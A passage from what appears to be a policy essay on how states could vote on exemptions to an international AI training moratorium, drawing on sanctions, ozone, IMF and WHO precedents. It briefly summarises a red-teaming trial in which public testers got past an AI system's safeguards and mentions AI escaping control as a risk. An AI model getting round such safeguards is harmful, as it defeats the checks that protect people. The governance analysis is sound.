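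The rule probably encourages governments to abstain. European livestock farmers depend on imported soy, much of it genetically modified, while many voters dislike modified food. A government that abstains can expect the imports to continue even though it did not vote for them, and can blame the Commission. Ministers could also abstain on the hospitals' request if they wanted the medical model but feared blame for an accident. If states regularly fail to decide, whoever decides in their place becomes the real approving authority, and joint approval turns into international approval.

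The EU partly resolved the conflict in 2015 by letting each country ban the growing of genetically modified crops on its territory. This would not work for a dangerous training run, because refusing to host the run doesn't protect a country from its consequences.

### Silence: aid to North Korea

The UN Security Council's 1718 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, oversees sanctions on North Korea. Aid groups need an exemption to bring in restricted goods, such as medical equipment with metal parts. The committee can approve a request by a no-objection procedure, in which the chair circulates it and it passes unless a member objects by the deadline.

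The committee published guidance for applicants on 6 August 2018 and revised it on 30 November 2020 (UN 2020). The revision lengthened the standard exemption from six months to nine, offered application templates, and widened faster procedures to cover extensions, amendments and sudden emergencies. Members had two working days to object to requests for COVID-19 aid, and the committee had approved nine requests this way by April 2021, according to the UN 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2021).

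Approvals had already risen from 15 in 2018, when aid groups complained of American obstruction, to 38 in 2019 (NK News). The chair gave no average processing times from before or after the revision, so the revision's effect on speed is hard to measure. Delays could be much longer than the two-day procedure suggests. A French group that asked in February to ship equipment for several projects did not receive approval for three of them until 1 August (NK News).

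The reform did not prevent long delays either. Seventeen aid projects waited about nine months from the first half of 2025, reportedly because the United States opposed them (The Asia Business Daily). The committee then approved all seventeen unanimously in early 2026, an unnamed source told reporters (To Vima's *UN panel approves sanctions exemptions for North Korea aid*). A silence procedure is fast when no member objects, but after an objection the request needs consensus again and the deadline no longer helps the applicant.

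In 2022, the Security Council removed the need to request exemptions for some kinds of aid. Its resolution 2664 created a standing exception to asset freezes for the payments and supplies needed for humanitarian work (UN 1718 Committee (2023)). The equivalent in an AI treaty would be to exempt a whole class of harmless models in advance.

### Silence with a final answer: the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set deadlines for disputed requests too. A country that wanted to sell Iran certain goods with possible nuclear uses had to send a proposal to the Security Council, which passed it to a working group of the deal's parties. The proposal then went through these steps:

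1. The parties had 20 working days to review it, with a possible extension of 10. If none of them disapproved, the group recommended approval.
2. If a party disapproved, any two parties could refer the proposal within five working days to the deal's Joint Commission, which had 10 working days to reach consensus.
3. If they didn't refer it, or the commission failed to agree, the recommendation was to refuse.
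4. The recommendation took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

An unopposed sale could therefore get an answer in about five weeks, and a disputed one in at most ten, not counting the time to pass papers between the bodies. A government could still block a sale, but it had to say so openly and couldn't keep the applicant waiting indefinitely.

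The channel handled only a few dozen proposals in its early years, and the United States left the deal in 2018, so it never had to handle a heavy workload. Its deadlines would suit the hospitals reasonably well. If forwarding and assessing their request took six weeks, as in the earlier example for joint approval, they would have an answer on day 77, or by day 112 if there were a dispute, whereas the farmers who needed methyl bromide waited thirteen months.

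### What happens when states do not agree

The default is the result that applies when states reach no decision. Suppose twenty governments vote on a request, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of voting yes and otherwise votes no. If approval and rejection each require 14 votes, each has a probability of about 6 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases, neither side gets 14 votes and the default applies. The request therefore passes about 6 percent of the time if the default is refusal and about 94 percent of the time if it is approval.

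| Case | What happens without agreement | Who has to act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear trade with India, before September 2008 | The ban stays | Supporters of the trade |
| Exemption for India, since September 2008 | The exemption stays | Opponents of the trade |
| Modified crops for import to the EU | The Commission decides, usually in favour | Opponents of the crop |
| Aid to North Korea, after an objection | The aid stays blocked | The aid group and its supporters |
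| Sales to Iran under the 2015 deal | Refusal by a deadline | Supporters of the sale |

When exemptions are refused by default, those who want one have to find the votes. The United States was able to campaign for three years for India's exemption from nuclear trade rules, but an aid group can't put similar pressure on the Security Council. A default of refusal is therefore easier to overcome for an exemption that a great power wants than for one that only hospitals want.

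### Choosing a default for a moratorium

When deadlock, neglect or a shortage of staff prevents a decision, refusing applications by default protects the ban, while approving them by default protects the applicant. Because a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo, training runs above the cap should be refused by default, not approved automatically as they would be under the International Seabed Authority's approach.

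Even if applications are refused by default, the treaty needs a deadline so that the hospitals know when to improve their application or give up. It could copy the Iran deal by requiring an answer within ten weeks and refusing any application still in dispute by then. If the objecting states also gave written reasons, the hospitals could address them in a new application.

Silence could count as consent for smaller runs, or for classes of model that every state had already accepted. But silence from a small state may mean only that nobody there has read the file. If 200 requests arrived each year, its officials would have to assess about four a week. The period for objections should therefore begin only after the technical body has published its finding, and small states could share a team of assessors.

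A treaty also needs a default rule for whether exemptions continue, since states may regret granting them. Under the Iran nuclear deal's unusual default, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted a similar rule for India's exemption, no single country supporting India could have preserved the exemption after an Indian nuclear test.

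For an AI exemption, the states could require the hospitals to pause halfway through training and continue only if no council member objected to the results of new tests. A hostile government could abuse this by demanding concessions after the hospitals had paid for three weeks of computing. However, developers routinely save copies of a model's parameters during training, so the hospitals could resume from the same point once the dispute was over. They might have to keep paying for 2,000 idle chips in the meantime.

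## Equal votes or votes weighted by computing capacity

Most of the vote counts so far have treated governments equally, whether they host a million AI chips or none. This follows the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality, which gives each state one vote. The alternative is weighted voting, in which a state's votes depend on something measurable, such as its population, its financial contributions or, under a training moratorium, its AI computing capacity. Weighted voting is less common but well established. According to Forethought, about a fifth of intergovernmental organisations used it in the decades after the Second World War. Developing countries began to oppose it in the 1960s.

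### One vote each

An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen, or that escaped its developer's control, could kill people in countries that have never trained a large model. Their governments have a claim to a vote on that risk, and being poor doesn't weaken it. States without developers also have no exemptions of their own to protect, so they can't trade approvals as the United States and China might.

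Giving each state one vote would give people in small states more influence than people in large ones. A two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members is 129 states, and the 129 smallest contain only about 8 percent of the world's population and very few of its AI chips. With that majority, they could approve a training run that every large country considered dangerous.

Small states' votes may also be easy to win. Each member of the International Whaling Commission, including landlocked Mongolia, has one vote, and both sides of the whaling dispute encouraged friendly countries to join. Critics accused Japan of buying support with aid, which its government denied. In 2006 the commission voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that the whaling moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in place because lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. An AI treaty with equal votes would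 need a similarly high threshold for exemptions.

### Votes for the states with the chips

Supporters of weighting argue that the states whose departure would end the agreement should have the most votes, because otherwise they will leave after losing an important vote, or never join. The ban would work as before if Tuvalu left, but the United States would take nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity with it. MIRI reasons similarly when it starts its council with only the United States and China.

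Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a shared laboratory whose members would vote in proportion to their investment, with the United States holding 52 percent of the vote. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The founders would be five English-speaking allies and four countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands and Japan. In another copy of the proposal, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the author concedes that this membership is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible one.

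The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has used weighted votes since the 1940s. Each of its IMF's 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. The IMF calculates quotas from each country's share of four world totals:

calculated share = 0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness to trade and finance + 0.15 × economic variability + 0.05 × reserves

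A "compression factor" then narrows the gaps between countries. In April 2016 the American quota was still about 33,000 times Tuvalu's. But every member also receives the same number of basic votes, so the United States has only about 560 times as many votes as Tuvalu.

The United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF. According to the IMF, changes to quotas need 85 percent, so the other members, with 83.5 percent, cannot pass them alone. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) calls this a "unique veto power" over major decisions. The United States has used it to delay change. In December 2010 the members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the reform took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. China's share is still about half of what the formula would give it.

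The comparison with the IMF also weakens the case for weighting votes by chips. IMF members get votes for putting their own money at risk, but a country that trains a dangerous model puts everyone at risk, so the same principle would spread the votes widely. The need to keep a powerful state in the agreement justifies letting it block decisions it can't accept, but not giving it enough votes to approve its own training runs against everyone else's wishes.

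### Where a veto begins

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent estimate, based on customs records and production data. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, and about 18 percent in all other countries. Suppose each state's share of the votes matched its share of capacity, and an exemption needed at least q percent of the votes. A state with s percent can approve an exemption alone if s ≥ q. It has a veto if the other states together can't reach the threshold, which means 100 − s < q.

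| Votes needed for an exemption | United States (72%) | China (10%) | All others together (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Decides alone | No veto | No veto |
| Two-thirds | Decides alone | No veto | No veto |
| 75% | Veto, needs 3 more points | No veto | No veto |
| 85% | Veto, needs 13 more points | No veto | Veto if they act together |
| 91% | Veto, needs 19 more points | Veto | Veto if they act together |

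With weighted voting and a two-thirds threshold, the United States could approve exemptions for American developers by itself. Everyone else would need its permission, including the hospitals if they were in Canada. The IMF's 85 percent threshold would end American control but give China no veto, and it is hard to see why China would join on those terms.

The shares are also changing. The United States received 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 to 63 percent a year between 2022 and 2024, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch AI's figures. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the American share of world computing power to reach 80 percent by 2028. If he is right, a 75 percent threshold that prevents American control in 2026 would no longer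 do so two years later. In the scenario in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the American share falls instead. China has about 15 percent in 2031, Europe 5 and other countries 11, which leaves about 69 percent for the United States.

### Which chips count

Negotiators would also have to agree on what to measure. China's share varies more than threefold between published counts:

| What the count measures | China's share | China has a veto if an exemption needs more than |
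|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips received since 2022 | 18% | 82% |
| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | 15% | 85% |
| Electrical power of the chips | About 11% | 89% |
| Computing power received since 2022 | About 10% | 90% |
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | About 95% |

The first figure is from Banyan Hill and the third is from Europe 2031, both using Epoch AI's data. The cluster count is from Epoch AI, and the last figure is from its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). China does better when the count ignores chip power, because many of its chips are older or weaker. Counting by owner would add to the American total, since five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI), some of it in data centres abroad. A country such as Malaysia would lose the votes for foreign-owned data centres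 on its territory, even though its government could switch those data centres off.

None of these figures is precise. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. Two analysts working separately for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both estimated the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, but they were confident only to within an order of magnitude. Estimates this uncertain are good enough for a debate about export controls, but they are a poor basis for deciding who has a veto.

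### Votes and voting power

A state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures influence by counting how often a member's vote is decisive:

1. List every group of members that has enough votes to pass a decision.
2. In each group, mark the members whose departure would leave the rest without enough votes.
3. Divide the number of marks each member has by the total number of marks.

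Imagine a council with four seats, for the United States, China, the European Union and all other states together. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the EU's share of computing power at less than 5 percent. If the EU has 5 votes, the United States 72 and China 10, the shared seat has 13. With a threshold of 80, six groups can pass an exemption:

| Group | Votes | Members it can't lose |
|---|---|---|
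| United States, China | 82 | Both |
| United States, others | 85 | Both |
| United States, China, EU | 87 | United States, China |
| United States, EU, others | 90 | United States, others |
| United States, China, others | 95 | United States |
| All four | 100 | United States |

The United States has six of the ten marks, China and the shared seat have two each, and the EU has none because its 5 votes could never change the result. Luxembourg was in the same position in the early European Economic Community, where it had one of 17 votes and a decision needed 12. Every other member had two or four votes, so the number of votes they cast in favour was always even. It could never be 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

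Changing the threshold redistributes the power completely:

| Votes needed | United States | China | EU | Others | Groups that can approve, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 75% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7 |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 6 |
| 91% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 2 |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

At a threshold of 75 percent, the EU has as much power as China despite having half as many votes, because the United States needs only one partner and any of the other three will do. Raising the threshold to 80 percent leaves the EU with no power. Negotiators who argued only about the number of votes could easily miss the threshold's effect.

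The index treats every group as equally likely to form, though the EU might side with the United States far more often than China would. It also combines the power to approve with the power to refuse. At a 91 percent threshold, China's third of the voting power is almost entirely a power to block, since China needs both the United States and the shared seat to approve anything. Combining the two powers is less of a defect for a moratorium than it would be elsewhere, because a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong approval.

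### A reward for buying chips

Critics of weighting can object that it gives the most votes to the countries whose companies created the danger, and gives every other country a reason to follow them. The second effect can be estimated. Suppose the treaty set the threshold at 85 percent and recalculated the votes every year. China would need more than 15 percent for a veto. If it bought enough chips to add x points to the present world total of 100, and nobody else bought any, it would need

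(10 + x) / (100 + x) > 0.15, which gives x > 5.9.

China would therefore have to expand its capacity by about 59 percent, equivalent to about 1.6 million more H100s on ChinaTalk's estimate. The United States would then have a reason to buy more chips too, and if the agreement collapsed, all the new chips could be used for the training it had forbidden.

Fixing the weights by each country's capacity on a date before the negotiations began would prevent countries from gaining votes by buying more chips, but the weights would soon be out of date. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even under a moratorium, countries would keep buying chips to run existing models.

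One advantage of weighted votes over equal votes is that governments would have a reason to declare their chips, if the treaty counted only chips that inspectors had seen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's total. China would gain votes by revealing these chips, but this would reward the smuggling.

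### Two majorities for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol originally included a form of weighted voting, which was later dropped. Under the 1987 text, the parties could tighten the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals by a two-thirds vote, but only if the states in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of those chemicals. The heaviest users therefore had the most influence, as the largest holders of chips would if votes on exemptions were weighted by computing capacity.

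In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to replace the consumption test with a double majority. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. They also created a fund to help developing countries stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the following year and India in 1992. The money probably attracted them more, but the new voting rule also gave weight to countries whose consumption was small but likely to grow. Weighting votes by present computing capacity would give such countries little weight.

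The fund's executive committee has seven members from each group. A two-thirds majority alone would take ten of the 14 votes, which one group could reach with only three votes from the other. The double majority requires at least four from each, so neither group can spend the money without substantial support from the other. In practice the committee decides by consensus, but each side knows it would need those four votes from the other to win a vote.

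An AI treaty could require exemptions to win a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the states without them. This would stop the United States from approving its own training runs and small states from approving exemptions alone. But it would not guarantee China or the United States a veto, and the treaty would have to add one if they insisted. States without developers would also have less reason to vote for exemptions than developing countries have to approve spending from the ozone fund, since they often receive that money.

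### Seats, chambers and population

The UN Security Council gives some states more power through permanent seats rather than weighted votes. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. By the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has 16.7 percent of the power and each of the ten elected members about 1.7 percent, if a permanent member's abstention counts as a no, though in practice it doesn't block a decision. All ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member. Reserving seats for states without frontier developers would therefore give them little power unless they could also block exemptions as a group.

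Permanent seats give countries no reason to buy chips, because buying chips can't earn them a seat. But permanent seats are also nearly impossible to change. An amendment to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, and India, now the most populous country, still has no permanent seat. An AI treaty could make its permanent seats expire after ten years unless the members renewed them, although the holders would resist this.

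Separate chambers can combine equal and weighted voting. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* takes Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for shared AI development, but leaves the voting shares to later work. From 1973, Intelsat weighted the votes on its board by investment, which depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Each state had one vote in a separate assembly. Under a moratorium, an assembly could similarly set the criteria for exemptions and a board with weighted votes could decide each request, so that small states would not have to study every file.

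A cap on votes would also help China. If the treaty limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes and divided the other 60 percent in proportion to capacity, China would have about 21 percent and the remaining countries 39. China would then have a veto at a threshold of 80 percent, whereas without the cap it would have one only at thresholds above 90 percent.

Weighting votes by population would come closest to counting the people at risk. India would have about 18 percent of the votes, China 17 and the United States 4. India and China together could block anything that needed two-thirds, while the United States could block nothing alone, so it would almost certainly reject this system. Population could still serve as a second condition for approval, as it does in the European Union's qualified majority. India has only 1.6 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to a 2026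 explainer by the Indian news site ABP Live, so its vote would be much smaller if weighted by capacity.

### What states without frontier developers want

No moratorium exists, and these states have said little in public about how to divide votes on exemptions. They have said much more about access. Dwan told Goldberg that developing countries wanted to discuss AI as a tool for development, along with capacity, access and inclusion. Many had lost ground economically after the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic and hoped AI would help them recover. She has recently seen more agreement that safety also needs attention.

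Their formal positions are similar. The African Union's 2024 strategy on AI calls for investment in infrastructure, data and skills. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 states as co-sponsors. Many governments also want to help make the rules. A UN advisory body reported that year that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

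A vote on exemptions would give these countries influence but not the models themselves. If the hospitals offered their diagnostic model to clinics abroad on equal terms, governments without developers would have a reason to approve the request. Their votes would also give applicants a reason to make such offers. The hospitals would probably find this easier than a military developer would.

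## Should technical findings bind those who decide?

Few of the delegates voting on an exemption could judge a training run themselves, however the treaty divides the votes. They would rely on the technical body's experts, as would a national regulator's commissioners or the members of an international council. If the experts reported that the hospitals' model might help someone make a pathogen, approving the exemption would be hard to defend. How hard would depend on the legal force the treaty gives the experts' finding.

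### Four strengths of a finding

The approving authority can ignore a purely advisory finding, as Japan's government could with the findings of the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. The experts then have only the influence that publicity gives them, and very little if their report is secret.

A treaty can instead let the authority depart from the experts' advice only if it gives reasons. Politicians still make the decision, but accepting the advice is easier than rejecting it. A minister who disagrees needs a written argument that will stand up to scrutiny from courts and other governments, and probably needs other experts to write it.

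A finding can also bind unless a set majority of governments rejects it, as the seabed commission's favourable recommendations do. Governments can then overrule the experts only when most of them agree to do so. If twenty governments each independently have an even chance of opposing a finding, at least two-thirds of them will oppose it only about 6 percent of the time.

If technical findings are fully binding, the experts who make them are the approving authority, whatever the treaty calls them. Governments would still appoint the experts and write their criteria, so they would fight over those choices instead.

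| Strength of the finding | Experts advise refusal, governments want to approve | Experts advise approval, governments want to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Purely advisory | The run goes ahead | No run |
| Advisory, with reasons for departing | The run goes ahead once governments justify it | No run once governments justify the refusal |
| Binding unless two-thirds reject it | No run, unless two-thirds overturn the finding | The run goes ahead, unless two-thirds overturn the finding |
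| Fully binding | No run | The run goes ahead |

A treaty can let an unfavourable technical finding block an exemption without making a favourable one guarantee approval. Under CITES, an unfavourable finding by the Scientific Authority blocks an export permit, but a favourable one doesn't oblige the government to issue it.

### The Commission and its medicines agency

The European Commission can reject expert advice on whether to authorise a new medicine, but EU law requires it to explain its reasons in detail. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses each drug's quality, safety and efficacy. The Commission bases its decision to grant or refuse authorisation on the committee's report, according to *Our Involvement in the CHMP*, a page by the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, one of Germany's medicines regulators. The Commission usually decides within 67 days of the committee's opinion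 (Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*).

The European Commission appears to depart only rarely from the European Medicines Agency's advice. In 2024 it declined to accept the agency's advice against renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and asked the agency to reconsider. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* called this "a very rare move" and attributed it to scientific questions from national experts and a court ruling on impartiality. The agency repeated its advice, and the Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025.

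Also in 2024, the Commission reopened the case of the cancer drug Aplidin after a long dispute over whether the experts had been impartial. The journalists' group Investigate Europe found it exceptional that the Commission acted before the EU courts had finished with the case. Here too, the Commission sent the question back to the agency instead of answering it itself.

The European Commission has overruled the experts at least once. Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug* describes the Commission's refusal to approve a French company's drug for a rare disease, although both the European Medicines Agency's committee and representatives of the member states had advised in favour.

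These cases suggest that a duty to give reasons is enough to make politicians follow experts nearly all the time. Similarly, the Commission has struggled to justify banning genetically modified crops that the food safety authority considers safe. But even if politicians rarely reject expert advice, experts don't necessarily hold the power, because they may avoid recommending things they expect politicians to reject.

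### Nine against, six in favour

The World Health Organization (WHO) treats expert advice as one factor among several. Its director-general may declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of outside experts. He must consider the committee's advice along with the information from affected countries, the legal criteria for an emergency, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic.

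In June 2022 the committee advised that the spread of mpox, then called monkeypox, was not an emergency. Eleven members held this view and three disagreed. WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus followed the advice. A month later, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000. The committee met again on 21 July and could not agree, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour, but Tedros declared one two days later.

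WHO's director-general said at a press conference that the committee advises and does not decide, and that he had acted as a "tie-breaker", although the committee had split nine to six (WHO transcript, 2022). Mike Ryan argued that the declaration did not go against the committee's advice, because it had reached no consensus and so had given none. Ryan also confirmed that no director-general had previously declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation since the current rules were agreed in 2005.

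The committee's report, also from WHO (2022), shows why the experts split. They had only moderate confidence in the data, even with more than 14,000 cases to study. Several arguments against a declaration concerned its possible effects, including increased stigma against gay men and unnecessary demand for vaccines. These concerns are reasonable, but knowing about viruses gives no one special authority to weigh them. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, called the split "baffling" because he thought the legal criteria were clearly met, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*.

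If the experts' finding had been fully binding, it would have prevented the declaration. If a finding had required consensus, there would have been none. An AI treaty therefore has to define in advance what counts as a finding when experts disagree. In this case, the politically accountable official was also more cautious than most of his experts. Under a moratorium, the cautious choice is to refuse, so governments should be free to refuse a training run that the technical body has cleared.

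### What the ozone experts recommended

The parties to the Montreal Protocol made their experts' advice on methyl bromide influential but not binding. In their decision on exemptions for 2005 and 2006, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they said only that governments "should endeavour" to allocate the quantities the experts had recommended. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/13*, which covered 2007 and 2008, they thanked the experts and set the permitted amounts in their own tables.

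The experts judged each use separately. Japan requested 4.984 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat chestnuts in 2012. The experts recommended 3.489 tonnes, 30 percent less, because another pesticide was available and farmers could soon start learning to use it. They accepted in full an American request for 3.73 tonnes for cured pork, because no alternative was registered. Both examples come from MBAO, a conference on alternatives to methyl bromide. According to the same source, a country had a better chance of success if it reduced its request before the experts saw it, so the experts influenced some requests before reviewing them.

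The parties were sometimes more generous than the experts. They approved more for Spain than the experts recommended in 2004. In November 2006 they granted the United States 5,900 of the 7,100 tons of methyl bromide it wanted for 2008, although the technical committee had advised a larger cut, according to Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006). Beyond Pesticides campaigns against such chemicals, and official figures show a smaller cut. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the American request for 2008 as 23 percent of the country's 1991 baseline and the grant as 21 percent.

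In every year from 2005 to 2013, the parties authorised between 86 and 95 percent of what the United States had requested. Experts with real influence could explain this, but so could governments splitting the difference. The departures in favour of Spain and the United States are what one would expect if governments bend to applicants, and errors in that direction are more dangerous for AI.

One of the Protocol's rules would be worth copying. It let governments control the general assumptions that experts applied to particular cases. The experts had to state and justify the standard assumptions behind their recommendations, and submit them to the parties for approval each year, according to UNEP. If the experts proposed to cut or reject a request, the country that made it could send further evidence.

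### Judging a model before it exists

A medicines committee has trial results from patients, and the mpox committee had thousands of cases, but experts who assess a training run in advance have only a plan, some code and a dataset. MIRI would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but its draft limits computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, either.

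Experts could compare the hospitals' run with earlier ones. Training DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same amount the hospitals plan to use. But the hospitals would train on different data and with newer, more efficient algorithms. From the comparison, experts could tell that the run is large enough to matter, but not what the model would learn.

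Tests on finished models have limits too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a trial in which paid testers tried to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten questions, though many had succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The trial tested safeguards, and a model's hidden abilities may be even harder to find than weaknesses in its safeguards. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to get around them.

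Experts reporting honestly on the hospitals' run would therefore give a wide range for the probability of danger, such as 0.05 to 5 percent. In the earlier example, the hospitals' home state would approve the run if that probability were below 1 percent, and a distant state only if it were below 0.1 percent. Both limits fall within the range, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute. If the treaty made the finding binding, the experts would have to choose a single figure, and that choice would decide the case.

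The burden of proof would matter just as much. Experts who had to refuse any run they couldn't show to be safe would refuse nearly all of them, making the exemption clause worthless. If they could refuse only runs shown to be dangerous, they would stop very few.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, technical findings bind countries without a veto, such as Canada, but are close to advice for the United States and China because each can veto them.

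### A council that could relax the limit

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts with a larger task, deciding when it is safe to raise the FLOP limit for everyone. States would appoint the council, and the limit would rise only with its approval. The states might ask the council to estimate the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement.

Finke gives two reasons why states might see this as a loss of sovereignty. A government may weigh the dangers differently from the council, for example by caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI systems that escape human control. Governments as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. Either way, they would be less likely to sign because they would have handed a judgement about acceptable risk to people who don't answer to their voters.

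Asking the council narrower questions would reduce the problem. States could list technical problems for researchers to solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements, and ask the council only whether a solution worked. States would still decide which problems mattered. But companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of each condition regardless of its purpose, and opponents of AI might try to prevent the conditions from being met.

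Finke recommends leaving the final decision to governments. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree on the conditions, they could either agree to extend the moratorium by two years or let it end. This protects sovereignty, but a deadlock over both the conditions and the extension would apparently end the ban. A deadlock over an individual exemption should leave the ban in place.

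### Experts who can refuse but not compel

The remaining option is to make the technical body's refusal binding and its approval advisory. A dangerous run would then go ahead only if both the experts and the governments made a mistake. However, a mistake by either would be enough to block a harmless run.

Suppose that governments judging alone would approve 30 of every 100 dangerous runs and refuse 10 of every 100 harmless ones. Suppose the experts are more careful and more cautious, so that they would approve 10 of the dangerous runs and refuse 20 of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

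| Who decides | Dangerous runs approved, per 100 | Harmless runs refused, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, ignoring the advice | 30 | 10 |
| Experts, whose finding is fully binding | 10 | 20 |
| Both, because experts can refuse but not compel | 3 | 28 |

Let p be the share of applications that are dangerous, D the damage from approving one, and B the benefit lost by refusing a harmless one. The expected loss per application is

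p × (share of dangerous runs approved) × D + (1 − p) × (share of harmless runs refused) × B.

If D is 99 times B, as in the hospitals' example, governments deciding alone do best when fewer than about 0.5 percent of applications are dangerous. A fully binding finding does best between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent, and the combination does best above that. If the damage were ten times greater, the combination would be best above about 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a binding refusal depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and a moratorium makes sense only if states already think that outcome would be very bad.

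The calculation overstates how much protection the combination gives, because governments would read the experts' report before voting and so would repeat many of its mistakes. If they approved everything the experts cleared, their vote would add no protection.

A binding refusal also answers only part of Finke's objection. A government more cautious than the experts can still refuse an exemption they would allow, but a less cautious one loses the final say over its own developers. That loss is easier to accept than having to let a rival's dangerous run go ahead, because the government loses only an exception to a ban it has already accepted.

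The greater risk is that the experts would abuse the power or be too afraid of blame to clear anything. If their refusals are binding, developers have more reason to win them over, and rival governments have more reason to place their own people among them. The EMA has lost a court case over conflicts of interest among experts who assessed a drug for alcohol dependence, according to Investigate Europe. Governments can also be slow to address such conflicts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 18* (2006) records that the ozone treaty's parties put off a Canadian proposal on disclosing their experts' interests. In AI, many of the people best able to assess a large model have worked for a company that builds them. Excluding them all would leave too few assessors, but the treaty could require them to disclose their interests and stay out of cases that involve a former employer.

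The treaty could also limit the grounds for refusal. Before training, the experts could block the hospitals' run for reasons they can check, such as dangerous virology data in the training set, poor security, or more computation than the purpose requires. Halfway through, they could test the partly trained model and stop the run if the model showed abilities on a list that governments had approved. They could include general unease about large models in their report only as advice.

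The hospitals should be able to ask a second panel to review a refusal. If governments also want the power to overturn a refusal, the majority voting to do so should include states that would gain nothing from the run. In MIRI's council of two, both powers would have to agree, because otherwise the United States alone could overturn the experts' refusal of an American run.

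## Can a constitution let an international body license AI training?

A treaty can give experts or a foreign government the final decision on an exemption, but a domestic court may refuse to enforce it. Whoever licenses AI training exercises public power, because they decide whether a company may do something the law otherwise forbids. Many constitutions limit who may hold such power, usually by requiring the holder to act under a law passed by parliament, answer to an elected government and accept review by a court. A Chinese inspector who could stop a training run in Texas would answer to the Chinese government, and American courts could not easily review the inspector's reasons.

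### The American case on methyl bromide

One American judgment deals directly with exemptions from a treaty ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for ignoring the conditions the Montreal Protocol's parties had attached to the American methyl bromide exemption for 2005. The NRDC complained that the EPA had not subtracted existing stocks from new production, had let users without an exemption buy from the stocks, and had not rechecked whether the amounts were as small as possible. The EPA wouldn't disclose the size of the stocks, but the evidence suggested they were at least as large as the whole exemption.

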